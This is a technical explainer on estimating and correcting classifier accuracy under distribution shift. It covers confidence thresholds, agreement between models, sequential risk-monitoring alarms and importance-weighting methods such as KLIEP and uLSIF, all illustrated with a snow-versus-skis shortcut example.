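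In tests on networks of the time, thresholded confidence was usually much more accurate than the alternatives. On new photographs collected to match ImageNet, a large set of everyday pictures, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, against 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. Errors were far larger when the new images showed the same classes but subtypes that were missing from the training data. On Living-17, one such collection, thresholded confidence was off by 11.4 points and average confidence by 26.1.

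Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which one feature always determines the label and another, the shortcut, agrees with the label at a rate that changes between source and target. For a linear classifier that gives some positive weight to the reliable feature, they prove that the accuracy estimated from thresholded confidence approaches the true target accuracy as the number of samples grows, even if the classifier also relies on the shortcut. Such a classifier is less confident when the two features conflict, so its average confidence falls as conflicts become more common. The proof also requires the reliable feature's distribution within each label to stay the same between source and target. If the feature's range shrinks in the target, the method overestimates accuracy.

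This result doesn't cover the snow-only model, because that model gives no weight to the reliable feature. The model has only two levels of confidence, and the threshold that comes closest to matching its 90.5% accuracy in autumn is below both. Its confidence therefore exceeds the threshold on every midwinter photograph, and its estimated accuracy is 100%.

### Agreement between models

Another approach compares the answers of several models. If two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points disagree on 10% of new images, their estimated error is 10%. Two snow-only models would never disagree, so their estimated accuracy would again be 100%.

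Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a larger collection of networks. Earlier research had found that, for many shifts, a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy puts different models close to a straight line, after a transformation of both axes. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the line is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

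Fitting a and b this way requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree, which can be measured without labels, often lie on nearly the same line as the networks' accuracies. So they fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target.

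For CIFAR-10 pictures with an artificial snow effect, the agreement line had a = 0.766 and b = −0.266. A network with 95% accuracy on the clean pictures would have an estimated accuracy of 84.0% on the snowy ones. The line fitted to the actual accuracies, with a = 0.762 and b = −0.289, gives 83.3%.

The method includes a check. If the agreement rates don't lie close to a line, the user should distrust the estimate. For four shifts, the table shows how well a line fit the rates, as R² (1 is a perfect fit), and the average gap between each method's estimates and the true accuracy, in percentage points.

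| New images | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The last two rows show that thresholded confidence can do poorly, even though it did well in the earlier tests. The camera traps are the closest of the four to seasonal photographs, and on them plain average confidence was slightly better than ALine-D and much better than thresholding. This ranking would be hard to predict without labels.

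A user with only one classifier can use versions saved during a single training run instead of training a whole collection. Baek and colleagues got average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points this way on two datasets. But the matching lines are a pattern seen in experiments with neural networks, and they didn't appear for other kinds of model.

The check can succeed even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose every network in the collection relies only on snow and makes a few random slips. Any two of them agree equally often in autumn and midwinter, because the slips don't depend on the season. The agreement rates lie exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 0, so the method wrongly predicts no loss.

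A more varied collection of networks would help. If one had learned the skis rule, its agreement with the snow rule would fall from 95% in autumn to 48% in midwinter. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test, the Detectron, that deliberately looks for disagreement. It uses "constrained disagreement classifiers", models trained to disagree with the original one within limits. In the skiing example, the search could start from the snow rule and look for a rule that gives similar answers in autumn but different ones in midwinter. It could find the skis rule if the limits allowed disagreement on 5% of autumn photographs. With the same limits, however, a search that started from the skis rule could find the snow rule, and would then wrongly suggest harm. Disagreement shows that rules with similar results on the autumn data can give different answers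 in midwinter, but it doesn't show which answers are right.

### What unlabelled images cannot determine

These failures have a common cause. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift allow just one labelling rule for the target. In their example, inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each label, and the proportions of the two curves change. The same unlabelled data are compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, but the classifier's error differs between the two, so no method can give the right answer in both cases.

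Covariate shift with overlap does leave only one rule. One can then estimate the target error by multiplying each labelled source error by the importance weight of its input. For the snow rule, with the four kinds of photograph in their usual order, this gives

0.05 × 0.40 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 25 + 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 0.55 × 0.145 = 0.518,

which is exactly the midwinter error. But in a set of 1,000 autumn photographs, 0.475 of the 0.518 would come from about 19 errors on snow without skis. The weights must also reflect the skis. If they depend only on the classifier's output, which here means only on the snow, the estimated accuracy is 91% again. And in the earlier variant with deep powder, even the full weights would miss the drop in the skis rule's accuracy.

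### An alarm based on new labels

A modest number of labels from the new season avoids these assumptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper confidence bound U on the source error and a lower confidence bound L on the target error. They raise an alarm when

L > U + ε.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between a classifier's true error and its observed error on n independent images. For a single check, the true error exceeds the observed error by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The same bound applies to the observed error exceeding the true error.

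Suppose that the snow rule makes 95 errors on 1,000 labelled autumn photographs, and that δ is 0.05 for each bound. Then

U = 0.095 + √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.095 + 0.039 = 0.134.

Someone then labels 100 random midwinter photographs and finds 52 errors:

L = 0.52 − √(ln 20 / 200) = 0.52 − 0.122 = 0.398.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm threshold is 0.184, and 0.398 is far above it. If the shift is benign, a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. This limit holds for covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture, provided the labels are correct and the photographs are a random sample of independent images, which a hundred pictures from two days would not be.

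Large increases in error take few labels to detect. At an error rate of 52%, 14 labels would be enough for this single check. If the error had risen only to 20%, it would take about 5,600, because 0.20 is barely above the threshold. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relationship for continuous monitoring, where the expected delay before an alarm shrinks as the increase in expected loss grows. The old data account for part of the difficulty, because uncertainty about the autumn error alone adds 0.039 to the threshold.

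Labels also make it possible to measure accuracy separately for different groups of images. Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients, and it can do the same for groups of images. The snow rule is right on 90.5% of autumn photographs, but on only about one of the 20 that show snow without skis. Checking that group would have revealed the weakness before winter. In practice, monitoring is often much less thorough. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

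They recommend testing first for a change in the data and, if there is one, running a separate test for a loss of performance. This saves labels, but an unlabelled first test would not detect a change in the labelling rule alone. Regularly labelling a small random sample would cover that case.

### Checking more than once

The bounds above hold for one check at a sample size fixed in advance. Recomputing L after every new label makes a false alarm more likely, just as repeating a two-sample test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated 0s and 1s whose true mean was 0.6. They used an ordinary lower bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they checked once, but when they monitored it continuously, the share of runs with at least one wrong bound quickly exceeded 10%.

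A Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee, but it ignores the overlap between successive checks and so makes the bounds unnecessarily wide. Anytime-valid bounds, also called confidence sequences, have to satisfy a stronger condition:

P(L is above the true target error at any time) ≤ δ.

The user can then check after every label and stop whenever they like. If the shift stays benign, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two δ values.

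The extra width can be moderate. For 100 labels and δ = 0.05, one anytime-valid version of Hoeffding's bound in the paper has a margin of about 0.14 instead of 0.12. If the 52 errors are spread evenly through the sample, L falls from about 0.40 to 0.38, which is still high enough to trigger the alarm. Other bounds, which adapt to the variance of the losses, needed fewer labels to detect harmful shifts in the paper's simulations.

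Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method by training a small network on handwritten digits and feeding it blurred, displaced or scribbled-over versions in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only displacement was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest alteration to a human eye. In another test, the classifier returned a set of possible labels, and an error was a set that omitted the correct one. They added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 pictures, and only the densest consistently raised an alarm.

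They also simulated pure covariate shift. The correct label depended on a point's distance from a centre, and the source data contained only the centre and one side of a surrounding ring. A straight boundary separated the two groups well but failed when the target data included the whole ring. The monitor detected the harm after a few labels.

If the target distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so good months can hide a bad one. Suppose we start monitoring the snow rule 60 days before the snow arrives and get one label a day. Even if we knew each day's true error, the running average would not exceed the autumn error by more than 0.05 until the ninth day of winter, and it takes longer with estimated errors.

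Starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does reduces this delay but weakens the guarantee. False alarms will eventually occur, though the average time until the first is at least 1/δ steps, or 100 days for daily tests with δ = 0.01.

### Adding machine-made labels

When labels are scarce, a second model can label many more images, and a few true labels can correct its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error at each time step as

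η × (error on the unlabelled images, judged by machine labels)
+ (error on the labelled images, judged by true labels)
− η × (error on the labelled images, judged by machine labels).

The last two terms correct for differences between the machine labels and the true labels. With η = 1, if the machine labels make the classifier look 10 points better than it is, the correction adds 10 points on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the machine labels are. The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine labels, and Zhang and colleagues set it from earlier data to reduce the variance. If the machine labels carry no information about the classifier's errors, the best η is zero and the estimate uses only the true labels.

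Suppose that the skis rule supplies labels for monitoring the snow rule in midwinter, with 100 true labels, 1,500 unlabelled photographs and η = 1. The machine labels put the snow rule's error at 52%, because the two rules disagree that often. They misjudge whether the snow rule is right on only 5% of photographs, so the correction is precise. The standard error of the combined estimate is

√(0.05/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,500) ≈ 0.026,

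against 0.050 for the 100 true labels alone. It would take about 375 true labels to do as well without the machine.

If another snow-only model supplied the labels, they would match the snow rule's output on every photograph, and the estimated error would be zero. Correcting this estimate with the true labels would raise it to about 52%. The machine labels would save no labelling work, but the corrected estimate would not be misleading.

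The alarm rule is still L > U + ε, with anytime-valid bounds around the new estimate. The guarantee is also unchanged and needs no assumption about the quality of the machine labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, using one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The network's running error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

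The gain was thus about 40 of the 200 steps between the onset of harm and the alarm, which is useful but much less than in the skiing calculation. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which many users would find too high, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms. In a further test on a language model answering questions, more accurate labelling models led to earlier alarms. The alarm came at step 450 on average with the best labelling model and at step 509 with the weakest.

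### Faults in the camera or the data pipeline

Error can rise because the world has changed or only because the way the data record it has changed, and the rise alone doesn't show which. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate these two causes. Their main example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a database fault replaces some customers' activity with zeros, which doesn't affect their likelihood of cancelling.

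The table compares two label-free ways of estimating the model's F1 score, along with simply assuming no change. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to similar old ones and keeps the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate on F1's 0-to-1 scale.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
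|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. Neither method was useful when both changes happened at once.

The same confusion could arise if a faulty exposure setting made all ground look white in autumn photographs. The snow rule would then answer "skiing" every time and be right on 43.7% of photographs, the share that show skiing. Importance weighting based on the apparent snow would treat these as ordinary snowy photographs and estimate an accuracy of 91%. That estimate would be wrong because the labelling rule for the recorded images has changed, even though the rule for the scenes has not.

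Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on old data that already have labels. Here, that would mean overexposing the labelled autumn photographs in the same way and counting the errors, which gives the correct figure of 43.7%. If the season has changed too, the old data also need weighting to match the new mix of scenes. Comparing the results with and without the fault then gives an estimate of how much accuracy a repair would recover, which helps in deciding whether to fix the camera before collecting new training images.

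In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both current performance and the benefit of repairs. The method requires knowing what the fault did, for instance from a log of camera settings, because the changed images alone may fit either explanation.

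## Reweighting the training images

Photographs of snow without skis are rare in autumn and common in midwinter. Importance weights can correct for this difference by making each autumn photograph of that kind count for more. We have already used them to find the snow rule's midwinter error from autumn labels alone, and applying them during training can also change which rule a classifier learns.

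### The weighting identity

The weight of an input is w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x). If we multiply each source loss by the weight of its input, the expected value becomes the error on the target. For inputs that fall into separate kinds, as in the skiing example, the derivation is

E_source[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)]

= Σ_x p_source(x) w(x) Σ_y P_source(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ_x p_target(x) Σ_y P_source(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

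= Σ_x p_target(x) Σ_y P_target(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= R_target(h).

In the second line, p_source(x) cancels with the denominator of the weight. This step requires overlap, because an input that never occurs in the source adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in the target. Replacing P_source(y|x) with P_target(y|x) requires the same labelling rule in both seasons. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation with integrals. The derivation holds for any fixed classifier and any loss function with a finite expected value.

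In the skiing example, the weights are 1 for snow with skis, 25 for snow without skis, 0.67 for bare ground with skis and 0.15 for bare ground without skis. The snow rule's weighted autumn error was 0.518 in the previous section, so its weighted accuracy is 48.2%, the same as in midwinter. The skis rule's accuracy stays at 95%.

The true weights average 1 over the source when there is overlap. In the variant where autumn has no snowy, ski-less photographs, they average 0.50, because half of the midwinter photographs have no autumn counterpart. An average well below 1 is therefore a sign of missing overlap, but some of the methods below remove this sign by forcing the weights to average 1.

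### Training with the weights

To train with weights, we minimise the weighted average loss over the n labelled source images:

(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

For a misspecified model, weighting leads to the best fit for the target as the sample grows. In the skiing example, it also makes the shortcut much less attractive, raising the skis rule's lead over the snow rule on autumn photographs from 4.5 to 46.8 percentage points.

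Importance weighting also changes the early steps of training. In the small model that added up a snow signal and a ski signal, snow dominated after one step if its signal was about 5% stronger than the ski signal. Weighting reduces the share of photographs on which snow is right minus the share on which it is wrong from 0.81 to 0.482 − 0.518 = −0.036, while the same difference for skis stays at 0.90. The snow signal would then have to be more than five times as strong as the ski signal to dominate.

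All this assumes that we know the weights, but we usually have to estimate them. We can calculate them if somebody selected the labelled images from the target images with known probabilities. An image's weight is then the overall probability of selection divided by the probability of selection for that kind of image. If annotators labelled 40% of an archive, but only 4% of its photographs without skis, each labelled photograph without skis would get a weight of 10.

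### Kernel mean matching

With four kinds of photograph, we could estimate the weights by counting, but the estimates would be imprecise. A set of 1,000 autumn photographs contains 20 ± 4.4 of snow without skis. Counting 16 would give a weight of about 31 instead of 25, and counting 24 would give about 21. Real photographs are all different, so counting is impossible. Estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing them also works badly when the inputs have many dimensions. The usual methods therefore estimate the ratio directly from source and target images, without using labels, and generally work on features instead of pixels.

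Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the weighted source images resemble the target images as closely as possible. With source images x_1, …, x_n, target images z_1, …, z_m and a kernel K, it minimises

‖ (1/n) Σ_i w_i K(x_i, ·) − (1/m) Σ_j K(z_j, ·) ‖².

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets, apart from small differences in the estimator. The user also sets an upper limit on the weights and a tolerance for how far their average may be from 1. The problem is convex, so a solver won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

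The result depends on the kernel. If the kernel distinguishes every kind of photograph in the skiing example, the best weights are the true ones, apart from sampling error. If it compares only whether skis are visible, all the weights can stay between 0.97 and 1.02, and the snow rule's estimated midwinter accuracy remains near 90.5%. The method gives weights only for the source images it was run on, so there is no simple way to check a kernel on held-out images.

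### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, designed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) to solve this problem. They write the weight as a function that can be evaluated on any image,

ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x),

where the φ_l are non-negative basis functions, such as bell-shaped bumps centred on some of the target images. Multiplying the source density by ŵ gives an estimate of the target density, and KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true target density to this estimate. That is equivalent to maximising

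Σ_j log ŵ(z_j), subject to Σ_i ŵ(x_i) = n and α_l ≥ 0.

The objective favours large weights where there are target images, and the constraint stops the weights from growing everywhere. With one basis function for each kind of photograph, each kind's optimal weight is its share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample.

This problem is also convex. Its main advantage is that we can choose the width of the bumps by cross-validation, fitting ŵ on some of the target images and averaging log ŵ over the rest. This requires no labels and doesn't hold out any of the labelled source images, which are usually scarcer. In a longer 2008 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues proved that with a fixed set of basis functions, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when both samples have size n. Their proof assumes that the true weights lie between two positive constants.

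### Least-squares fitting

Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared error of the weights over the source. Because w(x) p_source(x) = p_target(x), that error can be expanded without knowing w:

E_source[(ŵ − w)²] = E_source[ŵ²] − 2 E_target[ŵ] + constant.

Both expectations on the right can be replaced by sample averages. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, adds a penalty λ on large coefficients and drops the requirement that they be non-negative. The coefficients are then the solution of a system of linear equations,

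α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

where H contains the source averages of φ_k(x) φ_l(x), and h the target averages of φ_l(x). Negative values are set to zero afterwards. The method needs no iterative search, so trying many kernel widths and penalties is cheap.

The penalty shrinks the largest weights most. With one basis function per kind of photograph, the estimated weight is p_target / (p_source + λ). For λ = 0.01, the weight for snow without skis falls from 25 to 0.50/0.03 = 16.7, while the weight for bare ground without skis barely changes. This lowers the snow rule's estimated midwinter error from 0.52 to 0.35. Dividing the weights by their average of 0.82, so that they average 1, raises the estimated error only to 0.43.

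### The odds of a domain classifier

A domain classifier also gives weights. Let d(x) be the probability it assigns to "target", after training on n_s source and n_t target images. If that probability is accurate, then

d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = n_t p_target(x) / (n_s p_source(x)),

so

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

With 1,000 autumn and 500 midwinter photographs, we would expect 20 of the autumn ones and 250 of the midwinter ones to show snow without skis. The odds that such a photograph is from midwinter are 12.5 to 1, and correcting for the sample sizes doubles this to give a weight of 25. Leaving out the correction would halve every weight. This would not change which classifier minimises the weighted loss, but it would make the error estimate wrong.

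This method can use any classifier that outputs probabilities, including a large image network. However, when the probability is close to 1, a small error in it changes the odds, and therefore the weight, a lot. With equal sample sizes, the correct probability for snow without skis is 0.962, which gives a weight of about 25. A probability of 0.98 would give a weight of 49, and one of 0.93 would give 13. A domain classifier can therefore detect the season well and still give poor weights.

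### How well the estimates work

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested KLIEP on nine small datasets, five for predicting a number and four for classification. They trained on 100 labelled source examples and selected 500 target examples with a different input distribution. The table gives the average error on the target, relative to training without weights.

| Source of the weights | Average over nine datasets | Lowest and highest |
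|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | – |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 |
| Domain classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 | 0.92–1.30 |

KLIEP never did worse on average than training without weights, but its gain was only 6%. Badly estimated weights could do more harm than the shift, and a poor kernel width almost doubled the error on one dataset. The inputs had at most 21 dimensions, so the table provides little evidence about photographs.

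The weights become harder to estimate as the source and target distributions move apart, because few images are likely under both. Kimura and Hino describe telescoping estimation, which inserts intermediate distributions and multiplies the ratios between neighbours. If snow without skis made up 2% of photographs in autumn, 10% in late November and 50% in midwinter, the weight of 25 would be the product of two ratios of 5. Photographs from the weeks in between could supply the intermediate distributions, although each ratio has its own estimation error.

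Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted estimate into bias from wrong weights and random variation from the limited number of labelled examples. More labelled examples reduce only the random variation. They train a network to output weights that average 1, and can also require the weighted source averages of chosen features to equal the target averages. In the skiing example, one such requirement could be that snow appears in 90% of the photographs after weighting. On real tabular data, their network gave lower target errors than unweighted training and older ratio estimators. One of their guarantees held less often than stated, and how often it held in each data split varied with the size of the label shift, which the method does not correct.

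### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between models or settings. It splits the labelled data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. If all the labelled images are from autumn, it estimates the error on autumn images, so it may select a model that does badly in midwinter.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the weight of its input. When one example is left out at a time, the score is

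(1/n) Σ_j w(x_j) ℓ(h_j(x_j), y_j),

where h_j is the classifier trained without example j. That classifier has never seen the example, so the weighting identity applies to it. The expected score is therefore exactly the expected target error of a classifier trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss, model and training method, provided the weights are correct.

They illustrated the benefit by fitting a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve. The source inputs were centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2. They fitted the line with several strengths of weighting and used cross-validation to choose between them. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Always choosing the best strength would have given 0.069. The results were slightly worse when they estimated the weights from data.

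Sugiyama and colleagues argued in a 2008 paper that weights can be useful for choosing a model even when they aren't needed to train it. They were answering the objection that one could avoid weighting by using a model complex enough to contain the true rule, since covariate shift doesn't mislead a correctly specified model. But a model that is too complex makes very variable predictions, so someone still has to choose how complex it should be, and the shift biases that choice if they use ordinary cross-validation.

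However, a weighted score can be very imprecise. On 1,000 autumn photographs, the expected weighted error is 0.518 for the snow rule (standard error 0.108) and 0.05 for the skis rule (standard error 0.025), which is precise enough to choose between them. With 100 photographs, there is a 15% chance that the snow rule makes no errors on snow without skis, and its estimated error would then be only about 4%. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which estimates of a weighted classifier's error were consistently too low, even though the score is nearly unbiased in theory.

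### Effective sample size

In the skiing example, about 20 of the 1,000 autumn photographs carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size measures how much precision this costs:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

If all the weights are equal, it equals the number of images. If one image has all the weight, it is 1. For 1,000 autumn photographs, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

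0.40 × 1² + 0.02 × 25² + 0.03 × 0.67² + 0.55 × 0.145² = 12.9,

so the effective sample size is 1,000/12.9 ≈ 77.

If we divide the snow rule's weighted errors by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000, the standard error of the estimate falls from 0.108 to 0.055. Labelling 77 random midwinter photographs would give a standard error of 0.057, so the 1,000 autumn labels give about as precise an estimate as 77 midwinter labels would. More autumn labels for snow without skis would improve the estimate most.

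The formula measures the precision of a weighted average and does not apply equally to every model. A model with a separate parameter for each kind of photograph estimates the rate of skiing in each kind using only photographs of that kind, which all have the same weight. The weights cancel, so the fit is the same with or without them.

### Flattened weights and the choice of exponent

One way to increase the effective sample size is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the shift, and setting it to 1 corrects for it fully. The table shows the effect in the skiing example, with the weights normalized to sum to 1.

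| Exponent λ | Weight for snow without skis | Effective sample size | Snow rule's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 897 | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 539 | 79.7% |
| 0.75 | 11.2 | 204 | 66.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 77 | 48.2% |

An exponent of 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 77 to 539, but it makes the estimated accuracy more than 31 points too high. Flattening is therefore a poor way to estimate the loss. It can still help in training, since even with an exponent of 0.5 the skis rule beats the snow rule by about 15 points instead of 4.5.

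The compromise works better in the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x², where 90% of source inputs lay between 0 and 1 and 90% of target inputs between 1 and 2. The line fitted without weights had a target error of 0.26, while the best possible line has an error of 0.063. Taking square roots changes the weights from 1/9 and 9 to 1/3 and 3. The resulting line, y = 2x − 2/3, has a target error of 0.089. The flattened weights give most of the benefit of the full weights and raise the effective sample size from 12% of the data to 36%.

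Another way to limit the weights is to replace the source density in the denominator with a mixture:

p_target(x) / [(1 − α) p_source(x) + α p_target(x)].

These relative weights cannot exceed 1/α. They are also more stable to compute than a power of the ordinary ratio, because they don't require estimating a very large number first. With α = 0.1, the weight of 25 becomes 7.4, the effective sample size is 284, and the snow rule's estimated accuracy is 72%.

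*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* analyses how to choose the exponent for linear regression. As the sample grows, a correctly specified model approaches the same coefficients with any exponent, but a misspecified model is guaranteed to approach the best fit for the target only with the full weights. For a limited sample, the best exponent depends on the noise, the size of the shift and the quality of the estimated weights, none of which the user knows precisely.

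The paper fits the model with several exponents and averages the predictions, rather than selecting one exponent. It chooses the mixture from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The paper proves that when the model is misspecified, the chosen mixture does about as well, with enough data, as the best possible mixture of the same fits. When the model is correctly specified, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the mixture towards the unweighted fit. In simulations, the method often did better than rules that pick a single exponent. These results concern linear models with a fixed number of coefficients, so they don't establish which exponent suits an image network.

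### Unbounded ratios

Most theory assumes that no weight exceeds some fixed limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this is false. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target density is −log x. The weight is also −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

An unlimited ratio isn't necessarily a serious problem, because the harm depends on how often very large weights occur. In this case the average squared weight is 2, so the effective sample size is about half the number of examples. That is far better than in the skiing example, even though no weight there exceeds 25. But if the source and target are normal distributions with the same mean, and the target has twice the variance, the average squared weight is infinite. The effective sample size then shrinks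 as a fraction of the data as the sample grows.

Liu and colleagues require some power of the weights above the second to have a finite average, which is slightly stricter than requiring a finite average square. They first estimate the relative weight, which is easier to fit because it has an upper limit. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors in large weights. With α = 0.5, a true weight of 25 corresponds to a relative weight of 1.923. If the estimate is 1.90, about 1% too low, the conversion gives a weight of 19. A higher cap allows more of the true correction but also more estimation error, so they raise it as the unlabelled sample grows.

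A model trained with these weights can provably approach the true regression function at a nearly optimal rate if the number of unlabelled images grows as a power of the number of labelled ones and the relative weight is a smooth function of the input. The proof covers kernel methods with squared loss, not deep networks.

### Networks that fit every training image

Even correct weights can have little effect on a large network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* reported that weights lost their effect during training for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256.

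The log loss explains why. Let z be the margin, the amount by which the network's score favours the correct label. For large z, the log loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight w changes it to

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)).

A weight of 25 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 25, or about 3.2. That reduction matters when margins are around 5. But a network that labels every training image correctly can keep reducing its loss by increasing all the margins, and once they reach 100, a difference of 3.2 hardly matters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of this effect for networks that can separate the training data, meaning label every training image correctly.

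Real photographs are all different, so a large network could memorise each one. It might then rely on snow to the same extent with or without weights. The skiing example can't show this effect, because photographs of the same kind have different labels, and no rule fits all the photographs in its four kinds.

Stopping training early preserves some of the importance weights' influence. An L2 penalty does too, because it discourages large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* found that an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on a penalty unrelated to the seasons, and the paper leaves open how to choose that penalty.

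*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) changes the loss function instead. An interpolating classifier is one that fits all its training data. The paper studies losses that fall more slowly, like 1/z^α for large margins. With such a loss,

w / z^α = 1 / (z / w^(1/α))^α,

so a weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting from it. For α = 1, a weight of 25 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 25, whether the margin is 5 or 100. The paper shows that these losses respond better to importance weights even when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Weighting is therefore compatible with interpolation, but the usual log loss is a poor choice for it.

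A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of weighting fades during training. It used two-dimensional toy data and versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. Those experiments concern changes in label proportions, so they are only indirect evidence about reweighting images for a new season.

Weights can still be used to evaluate a network even when they no longer affect its training. The weighting identity holds for any classifier, including one that has memorised its training images, as long as we compute the weighted error on held-out images. Weighted cross-validation can therefore help us decide when to stop training or which network to use.

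### Weighting in a learned representation

Weights for whole images must reflect every difference between the seasons, including differences that have nothing to do with the label. If midwinter photographs are darker than autumn ones, dark autumn photographs will get larger weights. This reduces the effective sample size even if brightness is irrelevant to whether someone is skiing.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* avoids this by weighting in a learned representation. It first trains a network on labelled source images to produce a few features strongly related to the label. A domain classifier then estimates the ratio of target to source for those features, and a predictor learns from the features using these ratios as weights. The theory assumes that each stage uses separate data.

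The weight of a feature value is the average of the original weights over all source images with that value. If the representation is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to the label, this averaging leaves the weighted error unchanged and removes unnecessary variation from the weights. In the skiing example, a representation that records only whether skis are present gives a weight of 0.42/0.43 = 0.98 to images with skis and 0.58/0.57 = 1.02 to images without them. The effective sample size rises from 77 to almost 1,000.

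The paper calculates this effect in a model with independent features, only one of which affects the label. Each irrelevant feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density 1 + τ(2x − 1) in the target. When the predictor is a single constant, each irrelevant feature multiplies the main part of the excess error from original-space weighting by 1 + τ²/3. Twenty such features with τ = 0.5 would make that part about five times as large. Weighting only by the relevant feature avoids this increase. Unweighted training never reaches the best constant if the relevant feature has shifted.

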